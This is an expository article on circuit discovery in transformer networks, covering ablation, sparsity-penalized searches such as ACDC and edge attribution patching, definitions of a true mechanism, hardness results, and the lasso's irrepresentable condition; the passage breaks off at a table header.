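# When sparsity-penalized search recovers a neural network's true internal mechanism

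## Circuits, ablation and search with a sparsity penalty

A trained neural network does arithmetic with millions or billions of learned numbers, and training doesn't label what each one does. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that examines a network's internals to try to work out how it computes its outputs. Researchers often study one narrow behaviour at a time, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and look for the few internal parts that produce it. They call those parts and the connections between them a circuit.

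Researchers found the first circuits by hand. Many now use automatic searches that weigh how well a candidate set of parts reproduces the behaviour against how many parts it has. Statisticians have long penalized the number of variables in a model in a similar way, and have proved theorems about when this selects the variables that matter. It is much less clear whether those theorems apply to the parts of a network.

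### The network as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which copy information from one position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which applies the same nonlinear transformation to each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit has a higher predicted probability of coming next.

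The architecture is convenient to take apart because no component overwrites the vector. Each one adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: at any depth it is just the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. After layer $\ell$,

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(\sum_j a_{k,j} + m_k\Big),$$

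where $h_0$ is the embedding, $a_{k,j}$ the output of head $j$ in layer $k$, and $m_k$ the output of that layer's MLP. (The formula leaves out layer normalization, a rescaling step that most analyses fold into the neighbouring weights.) Every component takes the stream as its input. So its input is a sum, with one term for each component before it, and each of those terms is an edge: a connection through which one component reads what another has written.

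Components and edges together make up the computational graph. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model on which researchers first tested most of these methods, has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks across 12 layers. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in its graph, treating the query, key and value inputs of each head as separate. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph, and any subset of the edges is a candidate. That gives 2 to the power 32,491 candidates, a number with nearly 9,800 digits. The nodes can also be single neurons, or features that a second network has learned to extract from the activations, which makes the graph far larger.

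### Taking parts out

The next word after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) named this task indirect object identification (IOI) and generated sentences for it from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The paper measured success by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averaged a logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the right name above the repeated one 99.3 percent of the time.

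The circuit they proposed has 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others (S-inhibition heads, S for subject) reduce later heads' attention to the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. The odder members include negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely, and backup name movers, which mostly copy the name only when the regular name movers are disabled.

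Testing such a proposal requires running the 26 heads without the rest of the network. Later components still receive a sum with a term for each removed component, so each of those terms needs a value. Ablation means replacing a component's activity with a stand-in value, and researchers mainly use three kinds.

The crudest way to ablate a head is to set its output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, which they attributed to zero being an arbitrary value, since later components may depend on the head's average output as a constant. They used the mean instead, which preserves the constant and removes whatever varies from sentence to sentence. The mean depends on which sentences are averaged. In every IOI sentence some name occurs twice, so an average over IOI sentences would still carry that fact, which is part of what the circuit is supposed to work out. Wang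 and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences built from the same templates with three unrelated names.

The remaining option, called activation patching, is to replace the component's activity with its activity from a run on another input. In Hanna and colleagues' version of IOI, the second "John" becomes a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "John" and "Mary" about equally likely. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer this option because, they argue, zeros and averages can both put the network into states that no real input would produce. But patching isn't a safe default, because on two tiny transformers compiled to run a known program, their search did poorly with activity from other inputs and recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros.

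Since a component's input is a sum, the same trick works on a single edge. Give each edge $e$ from $u$ to $v$ a gate $i_e$, equal to 1 if the circuit keeps the edge and 0 if not. Hanna and colleagues then set the input of $v$ to

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \big( i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u \big),$$

where $z'_u$ is the output of $u$ on the altered prompt and $z_u$ its output in the current run, which already reflects any ablations further upstream. With every gate at 1 this is the ordinary network. With every gate at 0 it is the network running on the altered prompt.

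### Three tests of a circuit

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit, with everything else ablated, reproduces the full network's output. The IOI circuit's average logit difference is 0.46 below the full network's 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87 percent of the performance. Hanna and colleagues rescale the score so that the full network gets 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the altered one. Conmy and colleagues instead use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole probability distribution over next tokens and is zero only when the two distributions agree.

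A faithful circuit can still omit part of the network's mechanism. Wang and colleagues give a toy example in which a network computes the same thing in two separate subcircuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and outputs the OR of the results. $C_1$ alone is perfectly faithful, but the network uses both. A circuit is complete if it leaves out nothing the behaviour depends on. Formally, for every subset $K$ of the circuit $C$, the performance of $C$ without $K$ should be close to that of the whole network without $K$. $C_1$ does not meet this condition. If $C = K = C_1$, removing $K$ leaves an empty circuit that fails, while the network still succeeds because it has $C_2$.

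The number of subsets grows exponentially, so nobody checks them all. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and found small gaps. They then built subsets greedily, adding one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The gap reached 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference, so the field's most studied circuit fails their hardest test of completeness. Another test, which takes less compute, is to remove the circuit and run what is left. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) do this in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* and look for accuracy near chance, which is 50 percent for a choice between two names.

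Minimality guards against the opposite fault, a circuit with passengers in it. Wang and colleagues require that for every component there be some set $K$ of other circuit components such that, once $K$ is gone, removing the component makes a clear difference. The detour through $K$ is for redundancy: in the OR network, cutting $C_1$ changes nothing until one has cut $C_2$. All 26 heads passed, some by as little as 1 percent of the original logit difference. (Stricter senses of the word exist, up to "the smallest faithful circuit there is".)

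Wang and colleagues also assembled a smaller, naive circuit from the obvious heads, leaving out the backup and negative name movers. It was more faithful than the full 26-head circuit, with a gap from the network of 0.1 rather than 0.46. But its incompleteness was easier to show, because the network keeps working under random knockouts that break the naive circuit.

### The penalized objective

Automatic searches turn the trade between faithfulness and size into one number to minimize. In its general form,

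$$\text{mismatch}(\text{full network}, C) \;+\; \lambda \cdot \text{size}(C).$$

The mismatch can be a KL divergence, a squared error or a gap in logit difference, and the size is usually a count of edges or components. The weight $\lambda$ is the penalty for each edge or component, in units of mismatch. At $\lambda = 0$, no circuit scores better than the full network, since its mismatch with itself is zero. At a very high $\lambda$, the empty circuit scores best. In between, deleting any edge the best circuit keeps would raise the mismatch by at least $\lambda$, and adding back any edge it lacks would lower the mismatch by at most $\lambda$. So $\lambda$ sets how small a contribution still counts as part of the mechanism. Nothing in the network determines $\lambda$, and researchers commonly try a range of values.

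Some methods fix the circuit's size and minimize only the mismatch, as *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) does with a target for the fraction of edges removed. A circuit that minimizes the penalized objective for some penalty weight also has the smallest mismatch of any circuit its size, but a circuit with the smallest mismatch for its size may not minimize the penalized objective for any weight.

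When the search uses continuous weights, the result depends on how size is measured. The ℓ0 penalty counts the nonzero weights, and the ℓ1 penalty sums the weights' absolute values. In general, ℓ1 shrinks every weight it keeps, while ℓ0 either leaves a weight unchanged or sets it to zero. Suppose a single weight would be $b$ without a penalty, and the misfit is half the squared distance from $b$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 3$, ℓ0 leaves the weight at 3 because the penalty is the same for any nonzero value, while ℓ1 reduces it to 2. With $b = 1.2$, ℓ0 sets the weight to zero and ℓ1 reduces it to 0.2.

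ℓ0 sounds like what one wants. The trouble is that a count is flat everywhere except for a jump at zero, so it has no slope for an optimizer to follow, and the exact minimum can require a search through subsets. The ℓ1 penalty has a slope and is convex, so in a problem like linear regression every local minimum is also a global one. For gates that can only be 0 or 1, the two penalties are the same number.

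### How the searches work

Regression methods observe the network without ablating anything. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) record the activity of every component over many inputs, then predict later components linearly from earlier ones, with an ℓ1 penalty on the coefficients. This is the lasso, the method with the sharpest statistical results on correct selection. Nonzero coefficients become edges in the circuit. The method measures mismatch against recorded activity rather than the network's output. Yin and colleagues offer the linear model as a surrogate for the network's nonlinear computation.

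A larger family of methods scores edges by ablation. Conmy and colleagues' Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) starts from the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each component, it tries deleting each incoming edge by patching in activity from another prompt, and makes the deletion permanent if the KL divergence from the full network rises by less than a threshold $\tau$. Every accepted deletion therefore lowers the sum of the divergence and $\tau$ times the number of edges, so ACDC greedily descends the penalized objective with $\lambda = \tau$. On a task about completing year ranges ("The war lasted from 1517 to 15"), it kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had found all 68. But ACDC visits each edge only once, and in one experiment the order of the visits changed the result. On IOI, it recovered the negative heads only when $\tau$ was very small.

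ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge it tries. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effects of all edges with two forward passes and one backward pass. EAP scores each edge by multiplying the change in its activity between the two prompts by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activity, then keeps the $k$ edges with the largest scores. Keeping every edge whose score exceeds $\lambda$ would solve the penalized problem if the scores were exact and the effects of separate deletions added up. The effects don't add up in the OR network, and the scores are not exact. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak relation between estimated and measured effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), although EAP matched the hand-found circuits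 better than ACDC did on two of three tasks.

One source of error is that the gradient at the clean prompt can be flat even when the full change in activity would change the loss a lot. Hanna and colleagues' EAP-IG (IG for integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts' embeddings, and five blends were enough. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, a failure EAP-IG avoided. On IOI, however, with logit difference as the loss, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits chosen by measured patching effects quickly passed 0.8. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, report that a version of EAP-IG has the best average on MIB, a standard benchmark for these methods.

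Mask methods let the gates take values between 0 and 1 and adjust all of them together by gradient descent. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), a gate with an intermediate value passes a blend of the clean and the altered activity, an ℓ0 term pushes the mask towards a target sparsity, and a threshold sets each gate to 0 or 1 at the end. This approach optimizes the penalized objective directly, but the optimization is harder.

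With a high enough penalty or a low enough target, any of these searches returns a small circuit, whatever the network's internal mechanism. In the OR network, keeping both subcircuits doubles the penalty without improving accuracy, so at every $\lambda$ above zero the best-scoring circuit omits at least one of them. If they are the same size, the score favors neither. The naive IOI circuit has fewer heads and a smaller gap than the 26-head circuit, so by that measure it scores better at every $\lambda$. Chen and colleagues found two subgraphs of GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both do IOI with perfect accuracy but share only 96 edges. Whether a small circuit is the right one therefore depends on the network, the ablations and the search.

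## What counts as the true mechanism

To judge whether a search has found the true circuit, we have to define "the true circuit", which has at least four meanings. In a network built to run a known program, it can mean the parts that implement the program. In experiments that ablate components one at a time, it can mean every component whose removal changes the output on average (a non-zero average causal effect). In searches with a sparsity penalty, the target is the smallest faithful subgraph. Some researchers mainly want to find the high-level algorithm, regardless of which parts of the network implement it.

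### One network, four answers

These meanings can come apart in a network with six nodes. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a toy example with two input bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the nodes

$$v_1 = x_2,\qquad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\qquad v_4 = v_5 = x_1\oplus x_2,\qquad v_6 = x_2\oplus x_2 = 0.$$

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which is 1 when an odd number of its bits are 1. The output is the XOR of all six nodes. Since $v_2$ cancels $v_3$ and $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, the output is always $x_2$. Removing a node means leaving it out of the XOR.

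The smallest faithful circuit is $\{v_1\}$, because $v_1$ already equals $x_2$.

For the causal effects, remove one node at a time from the full network and count the inputs on which the output changes. Removing any of $v_1$ to $v_5$ changes it on two of the four inputs, and removing $v_6$ never does, so this target has five nodes. (The way of averaging matters. If changes from 0 to 1 may cancel changes from 1 to 0, the effects of $v_2$ to $v_5$ average exactly zero and only $v_1$ is left.)

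Now suppose an engineer built the network to scramble $x_2$ by XORing it with $x_1$ and then undo the scrambling, using nodes $v_4$ and $v_2$. The planted program is $\{v_2, v_4\}$, and the other four nodes are padding that doesn't change the output because they XOR to zero on every input. A different engineer could have started from $\{v_1\}$, padded it with the other five nodes, and ended up with the same network.

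The high-level algorithm, "return the second bit", doesn't specify any nodes, and 16 of the 64 subsets implement it. Whether $\{v_2, v_4\}$ runs the same algorithm as $\{v_1\}$ depends on how much detail counts, because both return the second bit but only one scrambles it first. For this reason, Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, tie each interpretation to a chosen level of abstraction. They argue that defining sameness without specifying a level gives pathological results.

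Sun and Toneva's method tests whether two models share an algorithm without anyone having to write the algorithm down. It alters parts of one model outside its circuit, producing a variant that should still run the same algorithm. It then checks whether the variant's internal representations are closer to the original's or to the other model's. If the two models share an algorithm, the variant should be closer to each about half the time, giving a score near 1. If the variant is always closer to its original, the score is 0. Sun and Toneva hand-coded six transformers that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by counting. The score averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the groups. On IOI, it averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between them, consistent with earlier work that had found different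 circuits in the two families. But making variants of a trained model requires already knowing which components lie outside its circuit. Any mistake in the circuit therefore carries over to the test, which still depends partly on where the algorithm is located.

Trained language models such as GPT-2 have no planted program to serve as the true mechanism. Theorems about the lasso assume something very like one, since they assume that an equation with fixed coefficients generated the data. The aim is to recover the equation's support, the set of variables whose coefficients are not zero. Anyone who applies such a theorem to a trained network therefore has to say what corresponds to the support.

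### Three ways to miss

A target is identifiable if unlimited data and the stated criteria leave only one candidate. In the six-node network, the four inputs are all the possible data, and 16 candidates are faithful on all four. Also requiring the candidate to be as small as possible leaves only $\{v_1\}$. That answer is unique, but it is wrong if the engineer planted $\{v_2, v_4\}$. No measurement on the finished network can show which mechanism was planted, because the two engineers' networks are identical.

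An estimator is consistent if it converges to the target as the data grow. Even when the target is identifiable, an estimator may not be consistent. One example is a search that, like ACDC, visits each node once and deletes it if the output stays the same. On the six-node network, this search deletes only $v_6$, whatever order it visits the nodes in and even if it tests every possible input. It never finds the smallest circuit, even though that circuit is unique and a different search would find it.

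Trying all 64 subsets finds $\{v_1\}$ immediately. The same exhaustive search would also be correct on GPT-2 small, but it could not finish in a reasonable time. The problem there is computation, not the evidence or the estimator.

### Kinds of minimality

"Minimal" is also ambiguous. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) gives the weakest definition. It calls a faithful circuit quasi-minimal if it has at least one known breaking point, a component whose removal makes the circuit unfaithful. The full six-node network qualifies because removing $v_1$ makes it unfaithful, even though $v_6$ does nothing.

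Removing any single component from a locally minimal circuit breaks it. The five nodes $v_1$ to $v_5$ form such a circuit, which is five times the size of the smallest one, and the gap can be arbitrarily large. In a network built from $v_1$ and 500 pairs of copies of $x_1$, the copies cancel, so the output is $x_2$. Removing any single copy leaves another uncancelled, which changes the output. All 1,001 nodes together form a locally minimal circuit, even though the smallest circuit has only one node.

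A circuit is subset-minimal if removing any of its components, whether one or several at once, makes it unfaithful. $\{v_2, v_4\}$ is subset-minimal because neither node alone gives $x_2$. But it is twice the size of $\{v_1\}$, which is the only cardinally minimal circuit, meaning the one with the fewest components of any faithful circuit in the network.

One-at-a-time deletion fails on the network with 1,001 nodes because adding a node to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. In that network, $\{v_1\}$ is faithful but $\{v_1, v_2\}$ isn't. Hadad and colleagues call a test of faithfulness monotonic if enlarging a faithful circuit never makes it fail, and prove that under a monotonic test a single greedy pass ends in a subset-minimal circuit. The usual tests aren't guaranteed to be monotonic. On IOI, the smaller naive circuit came closer to the full network than the 26-head circuit did,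 so a test with a tolerance between their two gaps would pass the naive circuit and fail the 26-head one.

A subset-minimal circuit can also be a poor answer, because it can be much larger than the smallest sufficient circuit. Suppose that in the OR network $C_1$ is a single component and $C_2$ is a chain of 100 components. If a greedy pass reaches $C_1$ before $C_2$, it deletes $C_1$, since $C_2$ is enough, and then has to keep all 100 components of $C_2$.

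### Proving that a circuit is faithful

Most searches measure faithfulness on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues prove it over a continuous range. Write $f_G$ for the network and $f_C(\cdot \mid \alpha)$ for the circuit with every other component fixed at the values $\alpha$. They require

$$\lVert f_C(z \mid \alpha) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta$$

for every input $z$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of one of the sample inputs.

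Software called a neural network verifier can bound a network's output over a region containing infinitely many inputs. A verifier normally works on one network, so Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, which they call a siamese encoding. The verifier then checks whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than $\delta$. In a second version, the two halves get separate inputs. The circuit runs on a sample input while the components outside it take any values they could have on inputs in the range. The proof then covers a range of ablation values instead of a single one.

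The networks were small image classifiers of the kind used in an annual competition for verifiers. The components were single neurons for MNIST (handwritten digits) and convolutional filters for the other datasets. Both searches below delete components greedily, using zero ablation. At each deletion, one search checks sampled inputs and the other requires a proof.

| Dataset | Mean size, sampled | Sampled circuits faithful over the whole range | Mean size, proved | Mean time, proved |
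|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The sampled search took less than half a second on average, but most of the circuits it found fail on some inputs close to those it checked. Adding a few components fixes these failures, but the search then takes longer. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

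They also bound the size of the smallest faithful circuit from below. A blocking set is a group of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. The smallest collection that includes a member of every blocking set found so far therefore can't be larger than the smallest faithful circuit. In some runs the greedy circuit was the same size as this bound, which proves that no smaller one exists. The argument needs a monotonic test, and their guarantee of monotonicity assumes that the network can produce any mixture of activations from different inputs. That assumption fails when two components always agree, as $v_2$ and $v_3$ do.

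All of these proofs depend on a faithfulness predicate, a yes-or-no test for which someone chose the range of inputs, the stand-in values and the tolerance. In the six-node network, checking all four inputs proves faithfulness, and the circuits $\{v_1\}$, $\{v_2, v_4\}$ and $\{v_1,\dots,v_5\}$ all pass. Such a proof rules out that a circuit matched the network only by luck on sampled inputs, but it gives no reason to prefer one of the three circuits, because each has a correct proof.

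### How hard the search is

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work grows with their size. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those where an algorithm can at least check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP, so if P differs from NP, as nearly everyone believes, no such algorithm exists. (An NP-complete problem is NP-hard and itself in NP.)

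Adolfi and colleagues apply this to multilayer perceptrons, with single neurons as the components. Their basic question is whether some circuit of at most $u$ neurons gives the same output as the network on one given input. This problem is NP-complete, and the proof works by turning a graph into a network. To test whether the graph contains a triangle, the network has one input neuron, a neuron for each point, a neuron for each line that fires only if both of its end points do, and an output neuron that fires only if at least three line neurons do. A faithful circuit of eight neurons (input, output, three points, three lines) exists exactly when the graph has a triangle. The same construction works for groups of $k$ points that are all connected to each other, and finding those is NP-hard when $k$ can be large.

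Shallow networks are no easier, since the network above has only four layers, one input neuron and connection weights of 1. Some hard problems do become easier when a quantity such as depth is small. A problem is in the class FPT if, for each fixed value of that quantity, the running time is a polynomial whose exponent doesn't depend on the value. W[1]-hard problems are not in FPT unless FPT equals W[1].

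| Query | One input (hard if P ≠ NP) | Every input (hard if P ≠ NP) | Depth and similar quantities small (hard if FPT ≠ W[1]) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a faithful circuit of at most $u$ neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | W[1]-hard |
| How many faithful circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard | #W[1]-hard |
| Can removing at most $u$ neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard | W[1]-hard |
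| Can patching at most $k$ neurons carry over another input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard | W[2]-hard |
| Do some $k$ neurons include a member of every faithful circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard | W[1]-hard |
| Does the output survive the loss of any $k$ neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard | coW[1]-hard |
| Find a faithful circuit and one breaking point | polynomial time | open | |

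Σ₂ᵖ is a complexity class that contains NP. On the further assumption that it is strictly larger than NP, finding a circuit that is faithful on every input is harder than finding one for a known input. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some circuits look faithful on a dataset but fail outside it. They also prove that, if P differs from NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the smallest circuit size. Whether such an algorithm could stay within some fixed multiple of that size remains open.

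None of these results assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete logic problem, takes time exponential in its number of variables $n$. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted ETH in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$. Such a running time, for example $2^{\sqrt{n}}$, can still outgrow every polynomial, so P may still differ from NP and the NP-hardness results stand. More specific claims about how slow a search must be, such as that finding the smallest circuit must take exponential time, lose their support. ETH also implies FPT ≠ W[1], so the refutation removes one of the main reasons to believe that these two classes differ, but it doesn't show that they are equal. Nothing gets faster in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation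 of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

Hardness results concern worst-case networks, and training may produce easier ones. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it.

Quasi-minimal circuits take little compute to find. If you remove components in a fixed order until none are left, the circuit starts out faithful and ends up unfaithful, so at least one removal must break it. Binary search can find such a removal, in about 15 tests on the graph of GPT-2 small. ACDC also runs in polynomial time, so Adolfi and colleagues don't expect it to solve the hard queries. They suggest that it gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can contain many components that do nothing.

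### Explanations that only have to work

Adolfi and colleagues don't conclude that people should give up, partly because they aren't looking for the one true circuit. They take the pragmatic view that an explanation should be short and let people predict or control the network in some limited sense. A quasi-minimal circuit contains a component whose removal stops the circuit from working, which is enough for some purposes. This view also makes non-identifiability much less of a problem. If $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2, v_4\}$ predict the same output on every input, someone who only needs the outputs can use either. Predictions can also be checked in GPT-2, which has no planted program to compare a circuit with.

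But whether a circuit is a good enough explanation depends on which predictions one needs. $\{v_1\}$ gives every output correctly, but anyone who takes it for the whole mechanism will expect removing $v_2$ from the full network to have no effect, and it actually flips the output on half of the inputs. Similarly, someone who has found only $C_1$ in the OR network can't switch the behaviour off by cutting it. Cutting a set with a member in every faithful circuit would do so reliably, but finding a small set of this kind is among the NP-hard queries. The more interventions an explanation has to predict, the more of the components with real effects it has to include, so a pragmatist who needs to predict many interventions ends up looking for much the same thing as someone who wants the true mechanism.

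## When the lasso selects the right variables

The theorems about the lasso take the true mechanism to be a linear equation for a response $y$,

$$y = \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_p x_p + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and most of the coefficients are zero. Call the $s$ variables in the support $S$ the true variables and the others irrelevant. The task is to find $S$ from $n$ observations.

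The lasso estimates the coefficients by minimizing

$$\frac{1}{2n}\lVert y - Xb\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert b\rVert_1,$$

where $X$ holds the data, with a row for each observation and a column for each variable. It selects the variables whose estimated coefficients are not zero. If every variable has mean 0 and variance 1, then $\Sigma = X^\top X/n$ is the matrix of their correlations, and nearly everything about the lasso's success depends on $\Sigma$.

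### The irrepresentable condition

At the lasso's minimum $\hat b$, no small change to any coefficient can pay for itself. If $\hat b_j$ is positive, raising it slightly lowers the misfit at the rate

$$c_j = \tfrac{1}{n}\,x_j^\top (y - X\hat b),$$

the covariance of $x_j$ with the residual, and raises the penalty at the rate $\lambda$. The two rates must be equal, so $c_j = \lambda$. If $\hat b_j$ is negative, $c_j = -\lambda$ for the same reason. If $\hat b_j$ is zero, moving it in either direction costs $\lambda$ per unit, so it stays at zero as long as $|c_j| \le \lambda$.

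Now leave out the noise, so that $y = X\beta$, and suppose the lasso has found the right answer, with zeros outside $S$ and the correct signs inside it. The residual then consists only of what the lasso has shaved off the true coefficients. Applying the equality to the true variables gives

$$\Sigma_{SS}(\beta_S - \hat b_S) = \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_S), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta_S - \hat b_S = \lambda\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\mathrm{sign}(\beta_S).$$

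Each irrelevant variable $x_j$ must have a covariance of at most $\lambda$ with this residual:

$$\big|\Sigma_{jS}(\beta_S - \hat b_S)\big| = \lambda\,\big|\Sigma_{jS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\mathrm{sign}(\beta_S)\big| \le \lambda.$$

The $\lambda$ cancels, which leaves

$$|Q_j| \le 1, \qquad Q_j = \Sigma_{jS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\mathrm{sign}(\beta_S).$$

This is the irrepresentable condition. The row $\Sigma_{jS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$ contains the coefficients from regressing $x_j$ on the true variables. $Q_j$ is the sum of those coefficients, with the sign flipped for any that belong to a true variable with a negative $\beta$. Since the condition does not involve $\lambda$, no choice of penalty can fix a design that violates it.

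The converse also holds. If every $|Q_j|$ is below 1 and the shrunken coefficients keep their signs, then $\hat b$ meets every condition for a minimum. Because the objective is convex, $\hat b$ is therefore the lasso solution.

Noise adds a random term to each irrelevant variable's covariance with the residual, with mean zero and a standard deviation of at most $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The requirement becomes $|\lambda Q_j + \text{noise}_j| \le \lambda$. If $|Q_j|$ is at most $1-\eta$ for some fixed $\eta > 0$, the requirement holds whenever the noise is at most $\eta\lambda$ in magnitude, which it will be with enough data. If $|Q_j|$ is 1 or more, the noise must have the opposite sign to $Q_j$, and symmetric noise does at most half the time. Wainwright (2009), in *Sharp Thresholds for High-Dimensional and Noisy Sparsity Recovery Using ℓ1-Constrained Quadratic Programming*, uses this symmetry to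 show that when the noiseless requirement $|Q_j| \le 1$ is violated, the probability of recovering the right variables and signs stays bounded away from 1 at every $\lambda$ and every sample size.

The condition is sufficient when it holds with a margin, but only the version without a margin is necessary. The "nearly" in "nearly necessary and sufficient" refers to designs where $|Q_j|$ approaches 1 from below as the data grow. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, proved both directions for a fixed number of variables, and the sufficient direction also when $p$ grows with $n$. Their definition of success includes the signs, partly because this makes necessity easier to prove. Zou (2006), in *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties*, independently derived a necessary condition. Meinshausen and Bühlmann had found the same condition while working out which variables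 in a Gaussian network depend directly on each other, and called it neighbourhood stability, as Meinshausen and Yu (2009) recount in *Lasso-Type Recovery of Sparse Representations for High-Dimensional Data*.

### An example with three variables

Zhao and Yu illustrate the failure with three variables. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent, and let

$$x_3 = \tfrac23 x_1 + \tfrac23 x_2 + \tfrac13 e,$$

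where $e$ is independent noise, so that $x_3$ also has variance 1. The response is $y = x_1 + x_2$. (Zhao and Yu use coefficients 2 and 3 and add noise, but 1 and 1 make the arithmetic easier.) Given $x_1$ and $x_2$, knowing $x_3$ doesn't help to predict $y$ at all. But the regression of $x_3$ on the true variables has coefficients 2/3 and 2/3, so $Q_3 = 4/3$, and the condition fails.

With unlimited data and no noise in $y$, the lasso minimizes

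$$\tfrac12(\beta-b)^\top\Sigma(\beta-b)+\lambda\lVert b\rVert_1,\qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&\tfrac23\\0&1&\tfrac23\\\tfrac23&\tfrac23&1\end{pmatrix},\quad \beta=(1,1,0).$$

Start with $\lambda$ so high that every coefficient is zero, and lower it. The covariances with $y$ are $\Sigma\beta = (1, 1, 4/3)$, so $x_3$ enters first, at $\lambda = 4/3$. While it is alone its coefficient is $4/3-\lambda$, and the covariance of $x_1$ with the residual is

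$$1-\tfrac23\left(\tfrac43-\lambda\right)=\tfrac19+\tfrac23\lambda.$$

That stays below $\lambda$ until $\lambda$ reaches 1/3, where $x_3$ has a coefficient of exactly 1. Then $x_1$ and $x_2$ enter together. Setting all three covariances equal to $\lambda$ gives

$$\hat b = (1-3\lambda,\; 1-3\lambda,\; 3\lambda).$$

As $\lambda$ decreases, the coefficient of $x_3$ shrinks, but it reaches zero only at $\lambda = 0$, where there is no penalty. The lasso therefore doesn't select $x_1$ and $x_2$ alone at any positive $\lambda$.

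The lasso selects $x_3$ because it can partly replace the true variables with a smaller penalty. A coefficient of $t$ on $x_3$ replaces $\tfrac23 t$ on each of the two true variables, so the penalty falls by $\lambda(\tfrac43 t - t) = \tfrac13 \lambda t$. But $x_3$ also adds its own noise, which raises the misfit by $t^2/18$. For small $t$ the fall in the penalty is larger than the rise in misfit, since the first is linear in $t$ and the second is quadratic. Their sum is lowest at $t = 3\lambda$.

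If the true coefficients are instead 1 and −1, the lasso never selects $x_3$, even though its correlations with the other two variables are unchanged. Here $Q_3 = 2/3 - 2/3 = 0$. The covariances with $y$ are $(1,-1,0)$, and for $\lambda$ below 1 the solution is $(1-\lambda,\,-(1-\lambda),\,0)$, whose residual also has zero covariance with $x_3$. The correlation matrix alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether the lasso will work, because that also depends on the signs of the true coefficients, which are unknown.

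An ℓ0 penalty, which adds $\mu$ for each variable selected, behaves differently. It is added to half the variance that remains after fitting the best coefficients for a subset. That half-variance is 1 with no variables, 1/2 with $x_1$ alone, 1/9 with $x_3$ alone, 1/10 with $x_1$ and $x_3$, and 0 with the true pair. The total is therefore $2\mu$ for the true pair and $1/9 + \mu$ for $x_3$ alone, so the true pair has the lowest total when $\mu$ is below 1/9.

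| | Nothing | $x_3$ alone | All three | $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
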